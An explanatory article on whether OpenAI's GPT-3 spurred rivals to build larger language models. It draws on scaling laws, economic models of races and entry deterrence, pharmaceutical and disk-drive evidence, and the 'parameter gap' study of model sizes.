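# Does one lab's very large AI model push its rivals to build larger ones?

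## What does it mean to say that one large model pushes rivals to build larger ones?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, translate or answer questions. In May 2020 the American AI company OpenAI described a language model named GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts this at ten times more than any earlier model of the same general design. Models had been growing quickly before that, but in smaller steps. The paper lists the earlier landmark models at 100 million parameters, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and, early in 2020, 17 billion, with no step much more than fivefold.

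Within two years of GPT-3's release, other developers had built models of 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) suggested a competitive reason in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*: a project that wanted to beat GPT-3 at generating text had to be bigger or bring some new insight. They offered this to explain why so few notable language models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters. They rated it the best supported of their hypotheses but doubted that it explained everything. They also concluded more generally that one well-funded developer, by suddenly building a much larger model, can drive poorer groups off a task and make richer ones spend more.

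This is a causal claim. Applied to GPT-3, it means that rivals built larger models than they would have if GPT-3 had never appeared, and nobody can observe what they would have built without it. The claim also depends on what "larger" means.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts each token in turn, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, meaning single additions or multiplications. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute is

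C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the six comes from. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, which adds four. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage; Brown and colleagues put that at usually less than 10% of the total for the models they compared. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens,

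C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

which agrees with OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10^23 apart from rounding.

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, determine most of the computation. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives measured or estimated figures for both kinds of model. In the table below, total size and training compute come from that paper, and the active parameters are calculated from the percentages it reports.

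| Model and developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer, Google | 1,500 billion | about 1.5 billion | 0.82 × 10^23 |
| GShard-600B, Google | 619 billion | about 1.5 billion | 0.13 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | 175 billion | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| T5, Google | 11 billion | 11 billion | 0.41 × 10^23 |
| Meena, Google | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion | 1.12 × 10^23 |

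GPT-3 ranks third in the table by total parameters but first, by a wide margin, by training compute. Google ran GShard-600B, a translation model with about three and a half times as many parameters as GPT-3, in April 2020, the month before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues therefore claimed the record only for "non-sparse" (dense) models. Meena, a chatbot with the fewest total parameters in the table, took more computation to train than the Switch Transformer, which had nearly 600 times as many parameters.

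### Scaling laws

Developers had a reason to think that larger models would perform better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and training compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that with ample data, each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and that this held over several orders of magnitude. They also advised developers with more compute to use most of it for a larger model and only a little for more text.

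The form that most later work uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never wholly predictable. The term A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. Likewise, B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens, and it shrinks as the data grow. Researchers estimate A, B, E, α and β by training many models and fitting the curve to their results.

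*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit of the formula that works out to E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and 0.353 for both exponents. With GPT-3's size and data, the penalty for limited size is 0.06 and the penalty for limited data is 0.13, for a total loss of about 2.06. A model of 17 billion parameters, the previous dense record, would reach only 2.13 on the same 300 billion tokens. To match GPT-3's loss, it would need about 2.7 trillion tokens, bringing its training compute to roughly 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On this fit, a rival could have matched GPT-3's loss with a tenth of its parameters but would have needed close to the same compute.

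That calculation is only an illustration. Its constants come from a different collection of text than OpenAI's, and 2.7 trillion tokens was a lot in 2020, when Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of GPT-3's training text, contained nearly a trillion words. The formula also has weaknesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any scaling law as a local empirical model, because its slope can differ between experimental settings. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts large runs poorly from small ones, and that its predictions get worse as the difference in compute grows.

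No rival had this formula in 2020. The published guidance, from Kaplan and colleagues, favoured larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues beat GPT-3 and several larger models with one of 70 billion parameters. A lab could therefore have felt real pressure to match GPT-3's parameter count even though parameters turned out not to be what it most needed.

### Larger by which measure?

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, notes that "large" has no official definition. The word may refer to parameters, memory, computation or dollars. Four measures matter for the claim about rivals: total parameters, active parameters, training compute and spending.

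A model's size can mean its total parameters, the parameters active for each token, or the compute used to train it, and a rival can easily build a larger model by one measure but not by another. A rival that answers a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model can announce several times as many parameters and still use less compute for each token. The claim that the leader pushed it to build larger is then true of total parameters but false of active ones. A rival that trains a smaller dense model on more text may match the leader's training compute with far fewer parameters, in which case the claim may be true of compute but is false of parameters.

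Spending is an even less direct measure of a model's size. Lohn estimates that a trillion-parameter model would cost about $25 million to train under the practice common before 2022, and about $650 million with the amount of text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Newer chips can also make the same amount of compute cheaper, so a lab that waits may match the leader's model for less money. The final training run is also only part of the total cost. Patterson and colleagues point out that developers often need many attempts before that run, and that most companies use more energy to serve a model to users than to train it.

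Most of the early evidence concerns parameter counts because they are easier to establish. Villalobos and colleagues observe that an outsider can usually work out a parameter count from a model's published design, whereas estimates of training compute are less certain. Lohn, however, considers compute the better guide to performance. Parameter count is therefore the best-documented measure but a fairly weak proxy for what rivals were competing over. By 2023, companies were also keeping the sizes of their largest models secret.

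### Four explanations of growing models

Even if the measure is settled and models did grow after GPT-3, the cause of the growth is still open. Villalobos and colleagues sort the possible causes into two groups: technical obstacles at particular sizes, and outside influences such as incentives and access to hardware. The outside influences need to be separated further, because they differ in what would have happened if the leading lab had held back. If competition drove the growth, the lab's rivals would have slowed down too, whereas if cheaper chips drove it, the lab would have lost its lead and little else would have changed.

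Competitive pressure means that a lab builds a larger model because a rival did, and would otherwise have scaled up less or later. The two labs must want the same thing, such as customers, researchers or a benchmark record, and a larger model must help them get it. Competition can also lead some labs to drop out instead of building a comparable model. According to Villalobos and colleagues, a group that cannot afford the new scale stops working on the task.

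In a demonstration effect, one lab shows that scale works and others act on that evidence, whether or not they are its rivals. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on an expert workshop, participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. A public laboratory with nothing to sell could draw the same conclusion as a competitor. Villalobos and colleagues do not separate this effect from competitive pressure when they argue that GPT-3 demonstrated the robustness of scaling and that its competitors therefore had to be big. If OpenAI had published its results and then shut down, the evidence about scale would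 have remained, but most of the commercial pressure would have gone.

A common cause, such as cheaper chips, new capital or a published scaling law, moves all the labs at once. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, and wrote that they expected larger models to perform better. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the field trained ever larger models "as a result" of that finding, although they also write of a "race" in their conclusion. The growth had started earlier. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) traces a "gold rush" of ever larger language models to the 2018 success of BERT, a Google model, and in Villalobos and colleagues' data model sizes grow faster from the middle of that year. Some of the growth after 2020 would very probably have happened without GPT-3, but it is difficult to say how much.

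The last explanation is a technical threshold. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that one computing node, a machine with 8 or 16 graphics processors, can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Beyond that, engineers must split the model across machines, which takes new code and expertise. This work is roughly the same however far past the threshold a lab goes, so a lab that has done it has good reason to build a much larger model. Models just above 20 billion parameters would therefore be rare even if labs ignored one another. The threshold can explain which sizes developers skipped, but not why models grew in 2021 rather than 2019.

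| Explanation | Timing | Chosen sizes | Labs that do not compete with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Rivals enlarge or hasten their plans after learning of the leader's model | Near or above the leader's, on whatever measure wins customers or records; labs that cannot reach it leave the contest | Little change |
| Demonstration effect | Growth follows the leader's published results | Whatever the new evidence favours within each budget; no special reason to pass the leader | They scale up as well |
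| Common cause | Growth begins before the leader's model, or in many labs together | In line with each lab's budget and the shared scaling law | They scale up as well, if the same chips, money or findings reach them |
| Technical threshold | Each lab jumps when it pays the engineering cost, whatever the leader does | Few models just above the threshold | They skip the same sizes |

Several of these causes can operate at once. A shared scaling law might lead labs to build larger models in general, while a rival's release determines which year a particular lab does so.

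The timing column can be misread in two ways. A very large model that appears within weeks of the leader's was almost certainly under way before the leader's release. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's training at about 15 days on 10,000 chips and Meena's at 30 days on 1,024, and a developer has to secure the chips, prepare the text and write the software before training begins. But a lab may also start early because it expects a rival to build a very large model and doesn't want to fall behind. Competition would then be at work before any release, and only evidence of what the lab's managers believed when they approved the project could distinguish it from a common cause, since the publication dates would look the same in both cases.

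## Why might a rival match a larger model, and why might it wait or stay out?

A company that learns of a rival's larger model can build one of similar size, wait until a similar model costs less, or settle for a part of the market where size matters less. Economists have studied choices of this kind for decades, mostly in industries where firms must spend heavily before they can sell anything. In their economic models, a large investment by one firm can make its rivals spend more or drive them out, depending on each model's assumptions about the prize, the costs and what each firm can see of the others' work.

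### Best responses

A firm's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what its rivals do. For a follower choosing the size of its next model, that depends on marginal profit, the extra profit from making the model slightly larger. The follower builds a larger model than it had planned if the leader's model raises this marginal profit, and a smaller one or none at all if the leader's model lowers it.

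*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) calls firms' actions strategic complements if more aggressive play by one firm, such as a lower price or a higher output, raises its competitors' marginal profit, and strategic substitutes if it lowers their marginal profit. Price cuts are often complements, because a shop that faces a cheaper competitor has more reason to cut its own prices. Output is often a substitute, because when one mine produces much more copper, the price falls and the other mines have less reason to dig. One lab's very large model pushes rivals to build larger ones only if scale is a strategic complement, which is not guaranteed. The leader's model may give rivals more to gain from catching up, or it may take so many customers that too few remain to pay for a second model of that size.

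Both cases can arise in a single contest. Suppose that two firms compete for a prize worth V, that the leader has spent y and that the follower spends x. Each dollar works like a lottery ticket, so the follower wins with probability x/(x + y). Its expected profit is

Vx/(x + y) − x

which is highest where x = √(Vy) − y. Take a prize of $8 billion, a figure invented for the purpose. If the leader spends $0.5 billion, the follower does best to spend $1.5 billion. Against $2 billion it spends $2 billion, against $4.5 billion it goes back to $1.5 billion, and against $8 billion it spends nothing. The leader's spending provokes the follower up to a quarter of the prize and discourages it after that.

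Only the best model holds a benchmark record. If the larger model always wins, a follower should build a slightly larger model than the leader's, or stay out if that would cost more than the record is worth. The record-setting hypothesis, which Villalobos and colleagues favoured as the explanation for the scarcity of models between 20 and 70 billion parameters, relies on this kind of contest. In the lottery, by contrast, if the leader spends $4.5 billion, a follower does best by spending a third of that, and it gains no special advantage by matching the leader's size.

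### Building to keep rivals out

A leader that foresees its rivals' response may choose its investment to discourage that response. Economists first worked this out for factories. In a 1977 model by Michael Spence, an established firm holds idle capacity so that a newcomer expects high output and low prices if it enters. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, explains Avinash Dixit's objection that this threat was not credible. Once the newcomer had entered, the established firm would lose money by carrying out the threat, so a newcomer that understood this would ignore it.

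Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, modelled how one established firm's costs can deter one possible entrant. The established firm pays for its capacity in advance and cannot recover the money. Each unit it makes, up to that capacity, then costs it only labour and materials, while a newcomer must pay for capacity too. The established firm therefore still wants to produce a lot after entry, and the newcomer stays out if the profit left for it would not cover its set-up cost. In this model, a larger leader deters a rival provided that the investment is irreversible, that the rival can see it and that it makes the leader cheaper to run afterwards. The University of Ferrara's teaching slides on the paper, which share its title, list two simplifications that matter for AI: the model ignores delays, and the firms play only once. Deneckere and Faith (2000), in *Capacity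 Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, let the firms build in turn and then compete on price. They found that, with delays, the established firm may keep idle capacity after all, and they trace the deterrent effects in their model to the time that firms need to build.

Some investments have the opposite effect. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) divide investments into those that make a firm "tough", such as cost reduction, and those that make it "soft", such as advertising that enlarges the market for everyone. To keep rivals out, a firm spends more than it otherwise would on tough investments and less on soft ones. If entry is cheap, the firm has to depart further from its own plans to keep rivals out, and it may do better to let them in. It may then hold back even on tough investments. In a 1983 version of their paper, Bulow and colleagues showed that firms whose actions are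 strategic complements underinvest in fixed costs, because a firm that equips itself to compete harder makes its established competitors compete harder too.

A very large language model probably both deters and attracts rivals. The leader has already paid for the computers and the finished model, so it can serve customers cheaply, which deters rivals. But by publishing what GPT-3 could do, OpenAI also showed customers and investors that such systems were worth paying for. This would attract rivals, much as advertising for the whole market would. The deterrent also wears off faster than a factory's, because a newer model can make an older one obsolete within a year or two.

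### Falling behind in a race

Capacity models explain little about timing, which matters a lot when being first brings a large reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a firm that is behind will keep competing. Earlier theorists had found that if past research gives a firm no advantage, firms compete hard until one succeeds, but if research is fully predictable, even an arbitrarily small lead makes every other firm give up.

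Their simplest model has two firms with the same costs and a patent worth V. Research costs c per unit of time. A firm's chance of success at any moment, μ(ω), rises with its accumulated experience ω, so its expected profit at that moment is

μ(ω)V − c

which is negative at the start and positive later. Research would pay for one firm alone but not for two that both carried on to the end. Neither firm can speed up, so the one that started earlier always has more experience. The follower might still get lucky and win. Even so, it drops out at once, however short the leader's head start. The argument runs backwards from the future. If both continued, a moment would come at which the leader could expect at least to break even against a competitor while the follower still could not. From then on the leader would stay whatever happened, so the follower would have to leave, having spent money for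 nothing. Foreseeing this, it never begins.

The result changes when the follower can overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues first show this by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first becomes the favourite, and the old leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and probabilities, the follower drops out at the start, competes for a limited time, or competes until the leader completes the first stage early enough to make the follower quit. Even a follower with a good chance of winning stays in only if it has some hope of becoming the favourite.

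Secrecy gives followers another way to catch up. In this model, each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late, and can advance one step at a low cost or two steps at more than twice that cost. Firms that are level both take two steps at a time if the finish is near enough. A firm that is one step behind may gamble on taking two, hoping that the leader is saving money by taking one. A firm that is two steps behind gives up, and the leader then advances one step at a time. A larger prize keeps the follower in for more of the race. Faster news of rivals' progress makes the follower drop out sooner, and as the delay shrinks towards zero, even a tiny lead ends the contest.

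On these assumptions, a much larger model deters rivals unless they have a chance of overtaking it, in which case it spurs them to compete. Secrecy about model sizes, which had set in by 2023, should then have kept more followers in the race, because leaders could no longer see how close those followers were. These assumptions fit AI only loosely, though. A patent race has one large prize, while several labs can sell similar models at the same time. The leader in a patent race also teaches its rivals nothing, whereas OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size, design and amount of training text in its paper on the model.

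Grossman and Shapiro modeled another two-stage race, in which the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder still if the follower draws level. If AI labs behaved like this, a burst of spending would come once a rival had caught up, rather than right after one lab jumped ahead.

A rival may also prefer to enter second. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models a growing market in which the innovator and the imitator pay different entry costs. The firms may race to enter first, which is called preemption, or each may wait for the other to take the expensive first step, which is called a war of attrition. In this model, a war of attrition is more likely when demand is very uncertain. Demand for large language models was very uncertain in 2020, which may be one reason some well-funded companies did not hurry.

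### Why rising costs can leave few firms

The race models take the number of competitors as given. The economist John Sutton asked how many competitors a market can support when firms can outspend one another. In his 1991 book, *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, he applied his analysis mainly to advertising, and he later extended it to research. His chapter in Sussex and Marchant's *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1999) gives a short version.

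Suppose that a firm which spends K times as much on research as any of its rivals can count on a gross profit of at least a fraction a of the market's total sales S, however many low spenders it faces. (Gross profit here means profit before research costs.) Suppose also that the largest existing firm has a share m of those sales. Its revenue is then mS, and it cannot go on spending more than that on research. A newcomer could therefore outspend everyone by the factor K for at most KmS, and it would earn at least aS. If aS is larger than KmS, the newcomer profits, and a market of many small firms cannot last. So the largest firm's share can never settle below

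a/K

no matter how large the market grows. If tripling the highest rival budget secures a gross profit of 30% of sales, for instance, the largest firm must hold at least 10% of the market. A growing market in such an industry does not make room for ever more firms. The firms already in it spend more instead.

The strength of this mechanism depends on how much research improves the product and how many customers a better product can take from others. Sutton contrasts large airliners with medicines. Airlines care mostly about the cost per passenger mile, so a better aircraft can win customers from every other manufacturer. But an excellent ulcer drug can't win customers who need aspirin. The mechanism also fails where research is a lottery that starts again each round. A firm that buys K tickets against N rivals with one ticket each wins with probability K/(K + N), so however much it spends,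 its chance of winning falls towards zero as the number of rivals grows.

Language models seem to fall between airliners and medicines. A model with ten times the parameters has about 16% less loss under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a modest return on a large outlay. But a better general-purpose model may take customers in many markets at once, as a better airliner does. If programmers, translators and students want quite different things, the market will support more labs. Sutton's argument doesn't cover who moves first or how soon the others react, but it explains how one process could produce both effects that Villalobos and colleagues described, with poorer groups leaving a task while richer ones spend more on it.

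### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, and all amounts are in billions of dollars. A leader has just released a very large model, and one follower must decide what to do. It can match the model at once for a cost of C and earn 5. It can wait a year, by which time the same model will cost only C/3, and earn 2.5, because the leader will have won many of the customers. Or it can serve a niche with a small model that it already has, and earn 1. Its profits are

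- matching at once: 5 − C
- waiting a year: 2.5 − C/3
- serving the niche: 1

The follower matches if C is below 3.75, because 5 − C (matching) is then greater than 2.5 − C/3 (waiting). It waits if C is between 3.75 and 4.5, because 2.5 − C/3 is then greater than both 5 − C and 1 (the niche). If C is higher, it stays in the niche.

| Cost of matching at once (C) | Profit from matching | Profit from waiting | Profit from the niche | Best choice |
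|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | Match |
| 4.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 | Wait |
| 6 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | Niche |

The follower could match the leader at a cost of 4.2 and still make a profit of 0.8. It declines because the other two choices are more profitable. An outsider who saw that the follower had no large model might wrongly conclude that it couldn't afford one.

Waiting is best only in a narrow range of costs, and that range depends heavily on the assumptions. If customers are slow to switch and a latecomer earns only 1.5, waiting is never the best choice. The follower matches if the cost is at most 4 and takes the niche if it is higher. If the cost falls within the year to C/10 instead of C/3, the follower matches only when C is below about 2.8 and waits when C is between that and 15. How quickly a follower's costs fall is therefore a central empirical question, and in AI they have fallen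 fast.

The example can also show why a larger model from a rival does not establish competitive pressure. When C is 3, the follower matches the leader, but it could build the same model at the same time for any of three reasons. The first is competitive pressure. Before the leader's release, the follower's small model might have earned 2.5, more than the 2 it could make by building a large one. The release cut the small model's earnings to 1, which made the large model worth building even though it was no more profitable than before. The second is a demonstration effect. The small model might have earned 1 all along, but the follower had given a large model only an even chance of working, so the expected profit from building one was 2.5 − 3, a loss of 0.5. Once the leader had shown that scale works, the expected profit rose to 2. The third is cheaper chips, which might have lowered C from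 6 to 3. In that case the follower would have built its large model even without a leader.

### Models written for AI

The best-known formal model of an AI race doesn't include the size of the AI systems. It comes from "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a random level of capability c and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability s.

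The result also depends on enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore prefers to lose as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, and the leader can take precautions up to that level and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and disaster follows in 60% of cases. A wider lead makes the outcome safer because the leader has less reason to hurry.

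Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can raise the danger, and that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. But teams in the model cannot buy capability, so a follower can respond to a stronger leader only by taking fewer precautions. The model therefore cannot show whether a leader's larger system leads rivals to build larger ones. It could do so only if capability depended on spending, as the chance of success does in the lottery and patent-race models.

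In a talk that November, *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek (2024) said that the effective computing power behind AI training was growing tenfold a year. He argued that scaling laws had made the investment possible. In the invented example, scaling laws raise a lab's confidence that it will earn 5 for its C, whether or not a leader has gone first.

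Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market could tip towards a dominant firm, and that AI developers could merge with the businesses above and below them in the supply chain. The 2025 version describes fierce competition among the leading developers, but also large economies of scale and scope, meaning that costs per user fall as a model serves more people and more kinds of product. Those economies may concentrate the market later. *AI monopolies*, the journal Economic Policy's summary of the study, attributes the risk of extreme concentration to the cost of computing and the amount of data that training requires.

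These assumptions are close to Sutton's. Performance depends on compute and data, which a developer must pay for before it has any customers, and a general model can spread that cost over many uses. Fierce competition can then leave few firms in the market, because it raises the cost of staying in. This prediction weakens if a latecomer can reach similar performance for much less than the leader paid. In Sutton's terms, outspending everyone would then no longer secure a lasting share of the market.

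### What happened in drug research and disk drives

The theory allows almost any response, so we need evidence to narrow the possibilities. Drug companies seem likely to race each other, since patents reward whoever is first and companies often release very similar medicines. Cockburn and Henderson tested this idea in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), using confidential records from ten large pharmaceutical firms. Five were American and five European, and together they accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered about 20 years and gave spending for each narrowly defined research programme, such as one class of blood-pressure drugs. Cockburn also describes the work in his chapter of the volume by Sussex and Marchant.

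If firms race, one company's spending on a programme should rise when its competitors spend more. The two economists looked for this after allowing for demand and for scientific breakthroughs, which could have led all the firms to invest at once. They identified breakthroughs by tracing the 100 most cited life sciences papers each year. A company's spending in the previous year predicted its current spending almost by itself, and its own sales of related drugs had a small effect. The firms were not simply matching their competitors' spending. Cockburn's chapter reports no correlation with competitors' spending, while the abstract of the original paper describes the correlation as weak.

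Cockburn and Henderson also compared firms' research productivity, measured as important patents per research dollar. They counted a patent as important if the firm had filed for it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. A company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive, whereas in a race for a single prize, one firm's success leaves less for the others to find. Firms apparently learned from each other's discoveries, which is closer to a demonstration effect than to competitive pressure.

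The study doesn't rule out strategic behaviour. Cockburn points out that a runner who starts 20 metres behind an equal opponent may sensibly give up. If firms gave up for this reason, their spending would also show little correlation. The data cover only ten firms and only drug discovery, not the later, costlier work of bringing drugs to market. The most useful lesson for AI may be the need to allow for breakthroughs that reach every company. Had Cockburn and Henderson not done so, they could have mistaken a shared reaction to science for a reaction to rivals. The same mistake is easy to make with labs that all read the same scaling law in 2020.

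In the disk drive industry, by contrast, Lerner (1997) found in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* that firms trailing the technological leader innovated more. The finding held when Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, financial constraints and the turnover of firms. It also matches a theory by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader has less to gain from a new product because the product partly replaces the leader's existing sales.

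One of Lerner's comparisons suggests that the ease of catching up, compared with breaking new ground, does not fully explain why trailing firms innovate more. Lerner reports that this pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own computers, for which strategic interaction probably mattered less. It was also weaker when many new firms were entering. If ease were the whole explanation, the companies making drives for their own use should have caught up just as eagerly as the others. A similar test for AI would compare commercial labs with public ones.

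A firm that loses a race may try a different approach instead of copying the winner. Thompson and Kuhn compared winners and losers of patent races and found that winners were 11% more likely to do related follow-on research and did 14% more of it. Losers seemed to be inventing around the winner's patent. Similarly, a lab that cannot profitably match the leader's scale might look for another design. It would then remain a serious competitor without appearing in a count of very large models.

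Drug companies have also followed one another faster over time. Adrian Towse and Trevor Leighton, in another chapter of Sussex and Marchant's volume, tracked 100 medicines of 19 types in Britain. The second product came 6.5 years after the first on average for types that first appeared in the 1960s, and two years after for those of the 1990s. Followers became cheaper too. Only two of 21 charged the market leader's price or less between 1969 and 1979, compared with 26 of 37 between 1990 and 1998. Some of this could reflect fiercer competition, but a company can hardly develop a medicine in two years. Sutton notes that Glaxo, a British firm, took five years instead of the usual ten to get its ulcer drug Zantac to market, and only by accepting great cost and risk. So most of the quick followers of the 1990s must have started before the leader's product went on sale.

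In Zantac's case, rivals did respond to each other. The market leader was Tagamet, made by SmithKline, and American regulators judged that Zantac added little or nothing to existing treatments. Glaxo relied on persuasion to sell it. In the three years before Zantac reached the United States in 1983, sales representatives had spent about 100,000 minutes a month talking to doctors about Tagamet. Glaxo launched Zantac with 150,000 minutes a month, SmithKline raised its own effort to about the same level, and both companies kept this up until the end of the decade. Zantac overtook Tagamet in American sales in 1987. Two later entrants won only 12% and 2% of the market. Sutton expects spending to escalate when products are close substitutes, as the two leading drugs were. But a company can add salespeople within months, by hiring them or by borrowing another firm's as Glaxo did, whereas Cockburn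 found that research budgets typically change little over three to five years.

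## Did language models cluster above GPT-3's size after 2020?

They did for about two years, at least among models researchers considered notable. Between May 2020 and the middle of 2022, developers published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a good number with 70 billion or more, but hardly any in between. Villalobos and colleagues called this scarcity the parameter gap and argued that GPT-3 had probably helped to cause it. They studied a fairly small set of models, and their rules for choosing them could have produced some of the pattern.

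### The models and their growth

Villalobos and colleagues collected the parameter counts of 238 machine learning models from the 1950s to 2022. A model qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, had widely accepted historical importance, improved on the best result for a relevant task, or was used in an important setting such as a major search engine. They took only the largest model from each paper. They sorted the models into language, vision, games and "Other", which includes speech recognition and systems that combine text with images. About 80% of the models date from after 2010, so the data for earlier decades are sparse.

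| Period and group | Models | Growth in size per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | about 1.2-fold | about 40 months |
| 2018 to 2022, all models | 129 | about 8-fold | about 4 months |
| 2018 to 2022, below the gap | 102 | about 3-fold | about 8 months |
| 2018 to 2022, above the gap | 27 | no identifiable trend | none |

After 2018, a single trend line explains only 31% of the variation in model size (on a logarithmic scale). The paper favors a description with two groups, in which smaller models continue the old trend at a faster pace and very large models form a separate cluster above them. It warns that dividing so few models by both date and size risks mistaking noise for a pattern.

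The paper describes the models above the gap as almost exclusively language models, but a footnote puts only 12 of them in the language category, which has 71 models in all. The other 15 models above the gap must belong to "Other", the only other category with models that large.

### Could chance have produced the gap?

Someone had noticed the gap before anyone tested it. In Shape of Code's *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (2022), a blog post from March of that year, Derek Jones plotted the sizes of 106 models and pointed out an empty band between 10 and 100 billion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues then asked how often a gap like this would appear by accident. They assumed that model sizes follow an exponential trend with random scatter:

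log(s) = βt + ε

Here s is a model's size, t is the year of publication, β is the growth rate, and ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero. The test had four steps.

1. They fitted β and the spread of the errors to the real models.
2. They gave each of the 238 models a new, random size, equal to the trend's value on its publication date plus a random error.
3. They measured the widest gap in the simulated sizes that had at least ten models on each side.
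4. They ran the simulation 10,000 times and compared the simulated gaps with the real one.

For the whole dataset, the estimated probability of a gap as wide as the real one arising by chance was about 1 in 100,000. The test was then repeated on each of the two categories with models above the gap. The probability was 0.23 for "Other", so chance is enough to explain the gap there, and 0.02 for language models.

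The language figure matters most for a claim about GPT-3's rivals, and it is far less extreme than the pooled one. The pooled estimate of 1 in 100,000 is also less exact than it looks. It must rest on some extrapolation, because the rarest result observable in 10,000 runs is 1 in 10,000. The test also looked at two categories separately, so chance alone would give a 1-in-50 result in at least one of them about 4% of the time.

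Step 3 sensibly counted gaps at any size, because Jones might have noticed an empty range at any size. This doesn't fully correct for testing a pattern on much the same models that had suggested it. The simulated models also follow one steady growth rate, whereas the paper's own regressions show growth becoming about nine times as fast in 2018. A low probability could therefore mean that the simplified trend was wrong, rather than that something kept developers away from one range of sizes.

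The range was never quite empty. The study left out a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, and versions of Google's PaLM and FLAN with 62 and 68 billion, because each appeared in a paper alongside a larger version. It also left out a 52-billion-parameter model from the AI company Anthropic because it met none of the criteria for notability. The study reasonably notes that these exclusions don't explain why so few papers had their largest model in the range.

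At least one model missing from the study's dataset falls inside its widest empty range. In February 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose largest version had about 41 billion parameters. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose staff wrote the study, now lists AlphaCode among its notable models. Adding it to the dataset would cut the widest empty range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of about two.

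### Hardware and budgets

Jones guessed that the gap came from bespoke hardware. By his rough figures, building a supercomputer becomes cheaper than renting cloud machines for a developer with about £100 million to spend, plus £10 million a year for electricity. A purpose-built system can also hold a larger model in memory. But Shape of Code presents the hardware explanation as an assumption, and Jones used the gap itself to decide which models to count as products of bespoke systems. Villalobos and colleagues rejected the explanation after finding that most models on both sides of the gap ran on chips that anyone could rent. The exceptions were a model from BigScience, an open research collective, and some of the Chinese models.

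They took the threshold at about 20 billion parameters more seriously. Above that size, a model no longer fits on one machine for training. A graphics processor of the time could hold only 1 or 2 billion parameters during training, because the usual training algorithm stores several extra numbers for each parameter. Developers could avoid splitting a larger model across machines by using slower memory elsewhere in the same machine, but this left the processors idle part of the time.

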